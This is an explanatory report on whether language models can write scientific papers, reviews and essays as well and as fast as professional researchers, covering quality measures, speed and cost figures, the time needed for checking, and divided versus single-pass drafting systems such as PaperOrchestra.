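# Can large language models write scientific papers and essays as fast and as well as professional researchers?

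## What does it mean to say that a language model writes as well as a researcher?

A large language model, or language model for short, is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Scientists use them to correct grammar, summarize articles and write code, and since about 2024 groups in universities and companies have also had them write whole essays, literature reviews and research papers. Some of these groups say the results match the work of professional researchers. That claim can mean several different things, and much of the disagreement about it seems to come from people testing different versions of it.

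A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a character). The model computes how likely each possible next token is, then software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. What the model has learned about science is stored in its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, and it has no store of documents to consult. When it writes from memory, it therefore generates references the same way it generates any other text, and it may produce a fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. The standard example is Galactica, Meta's 2022 model for scientists. Binz, Alaniz and colleagues recount in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) that Galactica went offline after three days because researchers found that it made up papers and attributed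 some of them to real authors.

A model can also write from documents that a program has found and added to its input. In *PaperOrchestra*, a system built at Google (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes relevant papers by searching the web, and software looks each one up in Semantic Scholar, a database of scholarly literature, and discards any it cannot match. The model then drafts from the abstracts of the remaining papers. This should keep out most invented papers, but it does less to ensure that the draft describes real papers correctly, since an abstract leaves a lot out. Searching also doesn't guarantee wide reading. In the same work, a rival system that gathers citations over several rounds cited about 14 works per paper, where the human authors had cited about 59.

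An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by itself, using tools such as web search or code. The model writes a command, then software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model continues. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a Linux computer, the open web, rented graphics processors and the ability to hand work to other copies of the model. A deep research system is an agent built to search many sources and write a long report with citations.

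### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of this claim is that a model drafts usable text from material that a researcher supplies. The cognitive scientist Eric Schulz and five coauthors defend something close to this in their contribution to the article by Binz and colleagues. They compare working with a model to working with a research assistant or a doctoral student, who can do excellent work but also make mistakes. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, wrote the first draft of their piece from notes of their meetings. PaperOrchestra is a system built for this kind of drafting. The researcher gives it a summary of their idea, a log of their experimental results, and the conference's template and guidelines, and it returns a complete manuscript.

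In its strong form, the claim means that a model can produce a paper a professional would be content to sign. Penn State describes a project in which the finance scholar Velikov and colleagues generated nearly 400 complete, "publication-ready" finance papers in roughly 12 hours, with AI supplying both the hypotheses and the prose. OpenAI has taken a similar position on mathematics. After critics attacked ten results from its model Astra, a spokesperson told Scientific American that the company takes responsibility for the results' correctness and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*).

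Terence Tao, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner, took a position somewhere between the two when he predicted in 2023 that AI of 2026, equipped with search and proof-checking tools, would be a "trustworthy co-author". According to The Decoder, the prediction proved accurate. A co-author does more than help with drafting, but still has a colleague who reads the manuscript before it goes out. In practice, the weak and strong claims differ most over that check. A usable draft may contain errors for the researcher to remove, whereas someone who signs a paper vouches for all of it.

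Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West reject even the weak form, in the same article by Binz and colleagues. They argue that a language model captures how word forms are distributed in text but none of the information that readers take from them. They add that people cannot help making sense of fluent prose, which makes it hard for them to judge. The first argument is less convincing now, because models have since proved open theorems and computers have checked many of the proofs. The second is about readers, so better models do not weaken it. If anything, more fluent text makes the problem worse, and it affects every measure of quality that relies on a reader's impression.

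### The jobs that make up a paper

Writing the text is one of several jobs in producing a paper, along with choosing the question, doing the study, reading the literature and checking the whole. *MLR-Bench*, a set of 201 research tasks for agents, divides the work into four stages (idea, proposal, experiment, writing), and a University of Florida test described in Marine Technology News' *Writing is Thinking* (2025) divides it into six. However the work is divided, an overall verdict on a paper mixes the jobs together. In *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, the immunologist Tregoning (2026) points out that the format suggests an orderly progression from hypothesis to conclusion that seldom took place. A reader therefore cannot easily tell from a paper who, or what, did which part.

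Models did well early at choosing research questions. New Atlas' *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts* covers an experiment in which 49 specialists in language processing wrote research ideas on seven topics, and expert judges found the models' ideas more novel on average. But a novel idea can still be a poor one to pursue. Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University, had agents generate 79 candidate questions from a local database. Zhu judged that 87 percent passed as a matter of form, meeting three basic conditions: the variables existed, the design suited the data and the statistical method was feasible.

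In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents matched professional researchers at engineering but fell far short in judgment and exposition. The experiment used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their literature review impressed the graders. But both of the agents' papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped good hypotheses after small, weak tests, and one grader called the prose "dense and heavily hedged".

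Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading. One experiment, repeated with a different model and different software, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with stronger models.

In mathematics, the pattern is nearly the reverse. Astra solved or advanced ten long-open problems, so it is at or above professional level at doing the study. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that people then prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help. The complaints were about reading and writing. The mathematician Stephen Miller said that one of the papers presented an argument as its own when he and a collaborator had published it in 2016. When OpenAI released several hundred more manuscripts in October 2026, Brendan Hassett of Brown University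 found that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

### Essays, literature reviews and papers with new results

An essay argues for a view or explains something, mostly using facts that other people have established. A good essay makes a worthwhile point, supports it with a sound argument and keeps the reader interested. The facts have to be right, but an accurate essay can still be worthless if it makes no worthwhile point.

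A literature review reports what a field has found on some question. Coverage and fidelity to the sources matter much more here, and a good review also explains how the findings fit together or conflict. Song and colleagues turned these criteria into a scoring scheme. They split each human paper's references into works it had to cite, such as the methods it builds on, and works that were merely good to cite, then counted how many of each a system found. On papers from one conference, their own system found about 64 percent of the essential works and 16 percent of the others. The scheme also penalizes purely descriptive summaries and padded reference lists. A review within a research paper must also show the gap that the new study fills, and Song and colleagues say that programs for writing long surveys often lack the context to do this.

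The results in a research paper have to be true, new and of interest to somebody. Clear prose matters less, though NeurIPS does score clarity alongside quality, significance and originality. How an author shows that a result is true depends on the field. Economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group that it did not. A mature paper of this kind must also show that the two groups were moving in parallel before the policy, that the estimate holds under different assumptions, and how the effect varies between subgroups. In mathematics, an author can supply a proof written for Lean, a program that checks every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Most other fields have nothing comparable,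 so a reader has to trust the authors or repeat the work.

### Peer review and preprints

Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by other experts before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor or program committee first rejects submissions that break the rules. Both agents' papers in the NeurIPS experiment would have been rejected at this stage because they exceeded the nine-page limit. Reviewers, who are usually unpaid, then score the remaining papers and recommend acceptance or rejection, and the editor or committee decides. Reviewers do not certify that a paper is correct. NeurIPS tells them to examine the core arguments but does not ask them to verify every line. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 AI-written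 preprints on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated one argument and the two papers that depended on it. The number of preprints a model has produced therefore does not measure their quality.

### Four ways to measure quality

In a blind expert rating, specialists score a text without knowing who wrote it. Blinding removes prejudice for or against machines, but it usually also means that the rater has not worked on the exact question and has only a few hours for the rating. Kirgis and colleagues gave up blinding to get graders who had worked on the same question for months, and they acknowledge that such graders may favor their own approach.

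In a paired comparison, a judge decides which of two texts is better, and a system's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its text is preferred. Song and colleagues had people compare PaperOrchestra's manuscripts with those of other AI systems. On overall quality, PaperOrchestra led by a margin of 14 to 38 percentage points, meaning its win rate minus its opponent's. A margin of 50 points could come from 75 wins against 25, or from 60 against 10 with 30 ties. The choice of opponent matters even more, because a large lead over other programs doesn't show how a system compares with a researcher. Showing that a model writes as well as a researcher therefore requires a human benchmark, which is a set of human-written texts to compare with the model's. Paired comparisons also work for other kinds of text. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan,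 2026) describes former journal editors mostly preferring a model's peer reviews to those of paid experts.

Peer review seems a natural test of the strong claim, but it is noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions independently. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also cheaply generate and submit many papers and announce only the one that got in. Trehan and Chopra (2026) set a better example in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* by reporting all four of their attempts, three of which failed before they yielded a paper. The fourth was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, but that venue required AI systems as first authors, and acceptance there is not equivalent to acceptance at an established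 conference.

A model judge is a language model that scores or ranks texts in place of a human expert. Developers rely heavily on model judges because they are cheap and can grade hundreds of papers, but the verdicts depend on the choice of judge. Song and colleagues had two judges review 100 human papers that ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, had accepted. One judge would have accepted 63 percent of them and the other 94 percent.

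### Which professional?

"Professional" can mean a typical working researcher, an author whose work a leading journal would print, or, loosely, anyone with research training, including a doctoral student. These standards differ widely. Schulz and coauthors have a student or assistant in mind. Song and colleagues use papers from top conferences as their human benchmark, so a manuscript that falls well short of it might still be better than what many working scientists publish.

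The verdict on AI-written economics papers depends on the standard they are judged by. A team led by Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich has made more than 200 of them public. *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, quotes an economic-policy researcher who had looked through nearly all of them. The researcher thought that very few of the topics were worth pursuing and that most of the papers were at the level of a beginning graduate student, and would reject them outright. The essential extra tests in a difference-in-differences study were often missing or included only for show. The researcher was judging the papers by the standard of a good journal. In a class of first-year graduate students, the same papers would be about average. Velikov's "publication-ready" is yet another standard, since some journal will publish almost any competent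 manuscript.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. In the study it covers, 900 agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research that was less novel than human work and still needed human guidance, which a supervisor might also say of a capable doctoral student's research.

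## How fast and how cheaply can a model produce a research text?

Speed should be easier to test than quality, since anyone can time a draft. Published times range from under a minute for a short text to ten weeks for a research project, and costs range from a fraction of a cent to thousands of dollars. Most of that spread comes from work other than writing, such as searching the literature and running experiments. A fair comparison with professionals also has to distinguish elapsed time (from the first instruction to the finished text) from working time (the hours a person spends on it), because someone who takes a year to write a review also does other things during that year.

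### Essays, reports and reviews

A model writing an essay from memory needs only the time it takes to generate the words. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test based on medical guidelines, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search wrote about 6,300 tokens per task in 56 seconds, for about 10 cents. At that rate, a 1,500-word essay (roughly 2,000 tokens) would cost about 3 cents and take under 20 seconds to write and about six minutes to read.

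Deep research systems are slower because they search and read first. In the same test they took two to six minutes per task, consistent with the "several minutes" that Google tells developers to expect in its *Gemini Deep Research agent* documentation. Their costs are less certain. A run of OpenAI's o4-mini system cost an estimated 7 cents in the test, based on subscription prices. A developer who ran Google's agent about 80 times a day complained on the company's forum, in *Google Gemini Deep Research Costs*, of paying about $200 a day, or $2.50 a run. That is one person's bill for a different system, but it is probably closer to the cost of heavy use. Prices also go out of date quickly. According to *Idea2Prior* (2026), OpenAI scheduled its two deep research models for developers to shut down on July 23, 2026.

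A systematic review is a more demanding kind of literature review. The reviewers search databases for every study on a question, screen the results against criteria set in advance, extract the data and often pool the numbers in a meta-analysis. *LUMEN* (2026) describes cooperating agents that do all of this in 3.5 to 10.8 hours, at a median cost of $22.65 in March 2026 prices. The researcher still has to validate and interpret the results.

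### Complete papers

In 2023 Tal Ifargan and Roy Kishony of the Technion in Israel had ChatGPT write a paper from a public health dataset in under an hour. The physicist Contaldi (2026) of Imperial College London gives the most detailed recent timing of a paper from existing data. Contaldi used Claude Opus 5.5 to study the growth of the preprint server arXiv and had a complete draft, with statistics and figures, about 3.75 hours after the first question. Downloading data took about 80 minutes of that time and ran while the model drafted. Contaldi estimates that the same analysis would have taken at least a working week without the model, which would make the draft roughly ten times faster.

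But Contaldi was busy for much of the session, which involved about 60 exchanges with the model, or about one every four minutes. The paper is dated October 27, five days after the first question, so turning the draft into a finished paper took more calendar time than drafting it.

Time and cost vary far more for papers that need new experiments. The first AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI and university researchers released in 2024, produced machine-learning papers for about $10 to $15 each. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version, which writes its own starting code, takes from several hours to over 15 hours. Newer systems cost less. *NanoResearch* (2026) reports that its system averages 1.05 hours and $1.43 per topic, compared with 1.93 hours and $6.04 for AI Scientist-v2. The NanoResearch averages come from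 a third round, when the system could reuse skills and notes from the first two. In the first round, it took 2.24 hours and cost $4.16. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) reports a cost of 31 cents for a bioinformatics manuscript.

These low costs are for small experiments. *AutoSci* (2026) needed about a day for each of two papers, one on making graphics processors run faster and one on drug discovery, and an automated reviewer judged the drug paper incomplete. *AppliedScientist* (2026) spends about nine hours and $65 just on revising an existing paper, with new experiments and five rounds of machine feedback. In *MatHarness* (2026), a materials-science project, the agent's quantum-mechanical simulations used about 970 hours of graphics-processor time over several weeks. At the $2 an hour that *NanoResearch* assumes, that comes to almost $2,000, and the language model itself cost far less.

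| Text | Source and date | Elapsed time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline task, model with search | *MedProbeBench*, April 2026 | about 1 minute | $0.002 to $0.15 |
| Guideline task, deep research system | *MedProbeBench*, April 2026 | 2 to 6 minutes | $0.02 to $0.08 |
| Systematic review with meta-analysis | *LUMEN*, June 2026 | 3.5 to 10.8 hours | $22.65 (median) |
| Paper from public data | Contaldi, October 2026 | 3.75 hours | not given |
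| Paper with small computer experiments | *NanoResearch*, May 2026 | 1.05 hours | $1.43 |
| Bioinformatics paper | *Prompt-to-Paper*, July 2026 | 1.7 to 3.2 hours | $0.31 |
| Paper with experiments | *AutoSci*, May 2026 | 22.6 and 27.3 hours | not given |
| Revision with new experiments | *AppliedScientist*, September 2026 | about 9 hours | about $65 |
| Materials-science study | *MatHarness*, November 2026 | several weeks | about 970 processor-hours |

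In the longest project covered here, described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent ten weeks looking for better neural-network designs. About 90 percent of that time went on training networks or waiting for a free machine, so faster writing would barely have shortened the project.

### How long professionals take

A systematic review takes an average of 67.3 weeks and five people, according to a widely cited figure based on 195 reviews that appears in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*. The 67.3 weeks run until publication and include the journal's peer review, according to *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, so they are a poor comparison for a machine's drafting time. The same paper puts the cost at around $140,000 per review.

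*How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* reports that researchers reviewing animal studies expected to need a median of 6.8 months, but took 11.5 months to submit a manuscript and 16.2 months to publish it. Submission is the better end point for comparison with a model's draft, though the 11.5 months are elapsed time, not hours worked.

Few teams record their working hours. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues report that their own review of a prostate cancer treatment took about 50 hours to search and screen, 4 to extract and analyze the data, and 30 to write. The total was about 84 hours, or roughly two working weeks. The review was fairly small, with 4,362 references to screen and 18 studies included. Medical librarians surveyed for *It takes longer than you think* reported spending a mean of 26.9 hours and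 a median of 18.5 on their own part of a review, which is mostly designing the search.

Sollini and colleagues then gave the same jobs to six chatbots in early 2025. Searching and screening took the models 5 to 30 minutes, and drafting took 5 minutes. Extracting the data took them 15 minutes to two hours, compared with four hours for people. Extraction was slow largely because some chatbots accepted only a few articles at a time, so a researcher had to keep uploading more. No model's draft was satisfactory, and the best search found 13 of the 18 studies, so these are times for unfinished work. The models are also well over a year old, and the researchers deliberately used simple prompts.

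### The otto-SR study

The boldest speed claim for literature reviews comes from *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025). The paper reports that otto-SR, a workflow in which one OpenAI model screens articles and another extracts the data, reproduced and updated 12 reviews in two days. The reviews made up a whole issue from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous medical reviews. The paper estimates that the same work would take about 12 work-years by traditional methods.

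They tested the workflow in four phases, described in the revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*:

1. In screening, otto-SR went through 32,357 citations from five published reviews. It kept 96.7 percent of the studies that belonged, while graduate-level researchers kept 81.7 percent. Both rejected about 98 percent of the irrelevant ones.
2. In data extraction, it got 93.1 percent of the data right and the researchers 79.7 percent, on 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Adjudicators who did not know where each answer came from had settled the correct ones.
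3. In judging the risk of bias in 345 studies, its agreement with the reference judgments ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, depending on the checklist.
4. For the 12 Cochrane reviews, it processed 146,276 citations and found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64. Some of the extra studies may simply be newer, since the aim was to update the reviews as well as reproduce them. After two people had verified the output, the effect in two reviews became statistically significant and the effect in one review stopped being so.

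This is strong evidence on accuracy, but the evidence on time is much weaker, because nobody measured the 12 work-years. In *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?*, Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2026) point out that the figure assumes one year per review. Reviews do often take a year from start to finish, but a work-year is a full year of one person's labor. Sollini and colleagues recorded 84 hours for one review. At that rate, 12 reviews would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a work-year. The Cochrane searches were almost three times as large on average, and adjusting for that gives roughly one and a half work-years. This is a crude estimate from one review, and a review by five people may well take far more hours, but the true figure could be several times smaller than 12.

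The two days also do not cover all the work involved. Two people had to review every discrepancy, and the revised abstract does not include their hours. The Cochrane authors had already chosen the questions and written the inclusion criteria, which otto-SR reused. The developers tested otto-SR on screening, extraction and assessing bias, so it did not write 12 new reviews. They have since removed the two days and the 12 work-years from the preprint's abstract, although both remain in the 2026 conference version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*.

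### Drafting is quick and checking is slow

In theoretical physics, where several groups have recorded the time spent on both stages, checking takes longer than drafting. Early in 2026, four physicists worked with OpenAI's models on a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. An internal model proved the answer in 12 hours. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the group then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. For the follow-up paper on gravitons, the newsletter Latent Space reports that generating the paper took under three days and verifying it took three weeks. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) likewise reports that most of the effort went into verification and writing up.

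In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz (2026) gives a fuller account of a calculation that Claude Opus 4.5 carried out entirely from text instructions. Claude finished a 20-page draft by the third day, but getting the results right took about another week. The whole project took two weeks, 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken three to five months without Claude when working alone, or one to two years with a graduate student, and describes the gain as tenfold. Checking was also faster, but only once Schwartz had specified which checks to run. Claude did each standard test in about five minutes, while a student unfamiliar with it might need two weeks.

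A made-up example shows how much the time saved depends on checking. Suppose a model takes 4 hours to draft a data analysis paper that would take a professional 40, and the draft contains 60 references, 100 numbers and a program. The checking times below are also assumptions.

| Checking | 60 references | 100 numbers | Code | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 h | 0 h | 0 h | 4 h | 10 times |
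| Light | 2 h: does each work exist? | 1 h: check 20 of them | 1 h: run it again | 8 h | 5 times |
| Ordinary | 10 h: does each support its sentence? | 5 h: trace all to the output | 5 h: read it through | 24 h | 1.7 times |
| Thorough | 20 h: read the relevant parts closely | 10 h: recompute them | 16 h: write it again independently | 50 h | 0.8 times |

The speed-up is H / (D + C), where H is the professional's time, D the drafting time and C the checking time. Even if drafting were instant, the speed-up with ordinary checking would be H / C = 40 / 20, which only doubles the researcher's speed. Light checking takes less time, but it is risky because it misses cases where a real reference does not support the text. In *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), even the most accurate of nine deep research systems got only 82.3 percent of its checkable statements right.

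The example treats the professional's paper as needing no checks. Professionals make mistakes too, as the otto-SR comparison shows, and a careful co-author would also check their draft. But someone who writes from sources they have read does part of the checking while writing, whereas someone who receives a finished draft has to start checking from scratch. How much of the gap this explains probably varies a lot between authors.

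The speedup is largest when doing the work takes far longer than checking it. Three to five months of full-time work is roughly 500 to 800 hours, so Schwartz's 50 to 60 hours of oversight would cut the human time by a factor of about 8 to 16. Computer-checked proofs should do better still, because a person mainly has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Literature reviews are at the other extreme, because checking whether a review describes 60 papers fairly means reading much of those papers, which is most of what the reviewer would have done without the model.

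### What the clock leaves out

Timing usually starts after someone has chosen the question. Schwartz picked a problem with an established method and a clear end point, and was confident of solving it without help. The two weeks don't include the years of experience behind that choice. When Schwartz asked the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, they all failed.

Gathering data is often the longest part of a study, and most of the fast examples avoid it. Contaldi's data, for example, were free to download. Laboratory work can take years even when the question and the design already exist. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites a project to replicate 193 experiments in cancer biology, where each replicated paper took 197 weeks and cost $52,574 on average. According to the same source, the price of models at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in late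 2022 to 7 cents two years later, but cheaper tokens do very little to shorten laboratory work.

Many figures also leave out failed attempts. The *MatHarness* agent ran 191 simulations, of which 58 appear in the reported results; the rest include necessary tests as well as restarts. Yamada and colleagues had people pick the most promising outputs at each stage before submitting three papers to a conference workshop, and they acknowledge that the same papers would have cost more without this filtering. Reviewers scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance. The cost per usable paper is roughly the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, so if each attempt costs $15 and one in four succeeds, a usable paper costs about $60. Trehan and Chopra had one success in four attempts, which suggests that this rate is realistic. The sum is still trivial, but someone has to read all four papers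 to find the good one.

Supervision time can also be easy to overlook. The ten-week neural-network project needed one to two hours of human monitoring a day during its active phases, to catch failures and get the agent working again. The people who ran it do not claim that this was cheaper than a human researcher.

### Writing with and without a model

Contaldi and Schwartz both compare the time their work took with their own estimate of how long it would otherwise have taken. Such estimates are easy to get wrong, especially for people enthusiastic about a new tool. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning some people to write with a model and others without one.

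In the best-known example, a 2023 experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 college-educated professionals wrote short workplace texts such as press releases and brief reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and evaluators rated their work about 18 percent higher in quality. The time saving amounts to a speed-up of about 1.7 times, far below the tenfold gains that individual scientists report. The gain might be larger now, since today's models are much better than the 2023 version. But it might be smaller for a research paper, because the tasks took less than an hour and didn't require writers to verify dozens of references.

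The study by Sollini and colleagues is closer to research, but it compares models with people and does not test researchers who use a model. They also did not assign anyone at random. Studies of preprint counts cannot show how using a model affects researchers' work either, because a researcher who posts more papers may be spending less time on each one or taking on easier questions.

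## Does dividing a topic into parts make the text better?

The fastest way to get a text from a language model is single-pass drafting, or asking for the whole text in one request. Most systems that produce long reports and papers use divided drafting instead. They outline the text, research and write its parts separately, then join and revise them. The developers of these systems usually report that divided drafting produces better text than a single pass. But their tests tend to change several things at once, and the few that separate these changes suggest that much of the gain comes from extra searching and revising, which a system can also do without dividing the text.

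### Where a single pass falls short

The simplest problem is length, because models often stop early. Yifan Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, cites a 2024 test in which models asked for 4,000 characters often stopped near 2,000. Current models can write far more in a single response, but an outline can still make the text longer. In Song's own test, one model wrote about 10,600 characters when asked for a ten-chapter text in a single request, and between 12,400 and 28,300 with four different outlining methods.

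A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the instructions, sources, notes and draft all have to fit. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FS-Researcher* that a deep research task can involve hundreds of web pages, which leaves little space for the report itself. They also found that a report the model writes in one go tends to read like "a mere list of facts".

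A model that searches and writes in one run often searches too little. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepResearch Bench, where a model judge scores reports on 100 research questions. The model scored 31.9 with only a search tool and 49.7 inside Google's deep research product, which plans and searches over many steps. Too little searching also shortens the reference list, and a research paper written from a single request may cite only about ten works.

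Zhang, Hu and Ou (2026) argue in *GEIS* that writing in a single pass also gives no one a chance to check the work partway through. A wrong number on the first page becomes part of the input for every later page. Later sections may build on it, and by the end the mistake can look well supported.

### How divided drafting works

The best-known early system is STORM, published by Shao and colleagues in 2024, which writes Wikipedia-style articles. According to Zhang and colleagues, STORM first looks at related articles to find different perspectives on the topic. It then simulates conversations in which a writer with one of these perspectives questions an expert, and it uses the answers to build an outline. After that, it drafts the sections with references. AutoSurvey, also from 2024, applied a similar approach to academic literature surveys. It drafted the subsections in parallel from an outline,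 then revised and merged them.

Newer systems follow roughly the same steps, starting with the outline. *Deep-Reporter* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives each section a short description of its scope and a checklist of facts and arguments to cover. A person can edit this outline before the search begins, when moving a topic takes a minute. Moving it in a finished report may mean rewriting two sections.

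Next, the system searches separately for each part. If the topic is sleep and memory, a single broad search will mostly return general reviews, whereas a search for a section on naps in older adults can find individual trials. In Deep-Reporter, a filter then discards passages and images that do not fit the section's checklist.

A system can write the sections in sequence or in parallel. Deep-Reporter writes in sequence, and for each new section the model sees a running summary of the report so far, to keep the overall line of thought, and the exact wording of the end of the previous section, to help with the transition. FS-Researcher also writes one section at a time. After each one, the model works through a checklist that includes whether any passage lists facts without explaining why they matter, and it marks the section complete only if it passes.

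Writing the parts in parallel is faster. In *SearchArt* (2026), a separate request produces each chapter from the user's original question, the chapter's outline and the evidence for that chapter. This keeps irrelevant material out of the input, but each request also lacks the text of the other chapters. *CogGen* (2026) describes a compromise in which each section's input also includes the outline of the whole report.

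To combine the parts into one text, SearchArt gives all the chapters to a model that smooths the transitions and makes the style consistent. Ordinary code, rather than the model, builds the reference list from stored records of the sources, so that each citation number matches one source.

The last step is revision, usually with a second model acting as reviewer. CogGen accepts a new version only if the reviewer finds that the report has clearly improved. Without this rule, a model can keep changing a text indefinitely, and some of the changes will make it worse.

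### PaperOrchestra

Song and colleagues provide the most detailed test of divided drafting for research papers. PaperOrchestra, their system for turning a researcher's notes into a manuscript, has five steps, and the second and third run at the same time:

1. One agent turns the notes into an outline. It plans the figures and the literature search, and lists what each section should say and cite.
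2. Another draws the plots and diagrams, then corrects them after a model has compared them with the plan.
3. A third finds and verifies papers from before the conference deadline, and writes the introduction and the related-work section.
4. A fourth writes the abstract, methods, experiments and conclusion in a single request, and builds the tables from the experimental log.
5. A fifth revises the manuscript in response to a simulated peer review. It keeps a revision if the overall score rises, or if the score ties and the detailed scores do not fall on balance. Otherwise it returns to the previous version and stops.

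The benchmark consists of 200 papers, 100 each from ICLR 2025 and CVPR 2025, a leading computer-vision conference. The researchers' notes were not available, so Song and colleagues had a model reconstruct them from the finished papers. For each paper, it wrote a summary of the idea and a log of the experiments, without the title, authors or citations. The reconstructed notes make the task easier than real writing in one respect, because they describe only work that had already turned out well. The models writing from the notes may also have seen the original papers in training, although they were told to use only the notes.

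PaperOrchestra was compared with a single request that contained all the notes and asked for the complete paper with its bibliography, and with AI Scientist-v2, which produced the paper that workshop reviewers scored highly enough to accept. All three methods used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the manuscript and, in the main comparison, received the figures from the original papers.

Two automated reviewers then accepted or rejected each manuscript. One comes from the AI Scientist-v2 project, and the other, ScholarPeer, searches for related work before deciding.

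| | Human originals | Single call | AI Scientist-v2 | PaperOrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per paper, CVPR | 58.5 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| Citations per paper, ICLR | 59.2 | 9.8 | 13.7 | 45.7 |
| Accepted by AI Scientist-v2 reviewer, CVPR | 71% | 33% | 22% | 48% |
| Accepted by AI Scientist-v2 reviewer, ICLR | 63% | 4% | 11% | 22% |
| Accepted by ScholarPeer, CVPR | 86% | 71% | 70% | 84% |
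| Accepted by ScholarPeer, ICLR | 94% | 72% | 64% | 81% |
| Model calls per paper | | 1 | 40 to 45 | 60 to 70 |
| Average time | | 3.3 minutes | 35.1 minutes | 39.6 minutes |

PaperOrchestra beat both rivals on citations and acceptance in every row. The size of its lead is much less certain, because one of the two reviewers would accept 4 percent of the single-call ICLR papers and the other would accept 72 percent. The acceptance rates are safer to read as rankings than as estimates of what a real conference would do.

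Song and colleagues also recruited 11 AI researchers, who made 180 blind comparisons on a sample of 40 papers, answering 12 detailed questions about each pair before choosing a winner. The raters preferred PaperOrchestra's introductions and related-work sections to those of the rival systems by 50 to 68 percentage points, compared with 14 to 38 points for whole papers. This difference would make sense if most of the improvement came from the literature search, which matters most in those sections. When models judged whole papers, PaperOrchestra's lead over the single call was much larger, at 52 to 88 points.

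The human ratings deserve more weight, particularly for the literature sections. There, the raters' preferences had a correlation of only 0.09 with one model judge's and 0.28 with the other's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Song and colleagues found on inspection that the model judges rewarded rigid formatting, such as explicit paragraphs on the problem, the gap and the solution. The researchers who rated the texts preferred dense, factual writing that flowed well.

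### What else changed besides the division

Working in stages is not enough by itself to improve a paper. AI Scientist-v2 gathers citations over 20 rounds, drafts the paper, reflects on the draft three times and has a model criticize the figures, yet it trailed the single call in three of the four acceptance comparisons. One of these gaps is a single paper in a hundred (70 against 71 percent), but the others are 8 and 11 points. It also found only 36 percent of the essential references for the CVPR papers, while the single call found 61 percent. The experimental logs name many of the datasets and rival methods, so a model can cite the obvious works without searching.

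The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AI Scientist-v2, which its developers built to write up its own experiments, not someone else's notes. Still, it shows that a system can make over 40 model calls in a seemingly sensible order and produce a worse paper than a single call would.

PaperOrchestra doesn't really divide the text by section either, since one request produces all the core sections. It divides the work among agents, so that one plans, another searches, and others write and revise. Several features other than this division could explain its lead.

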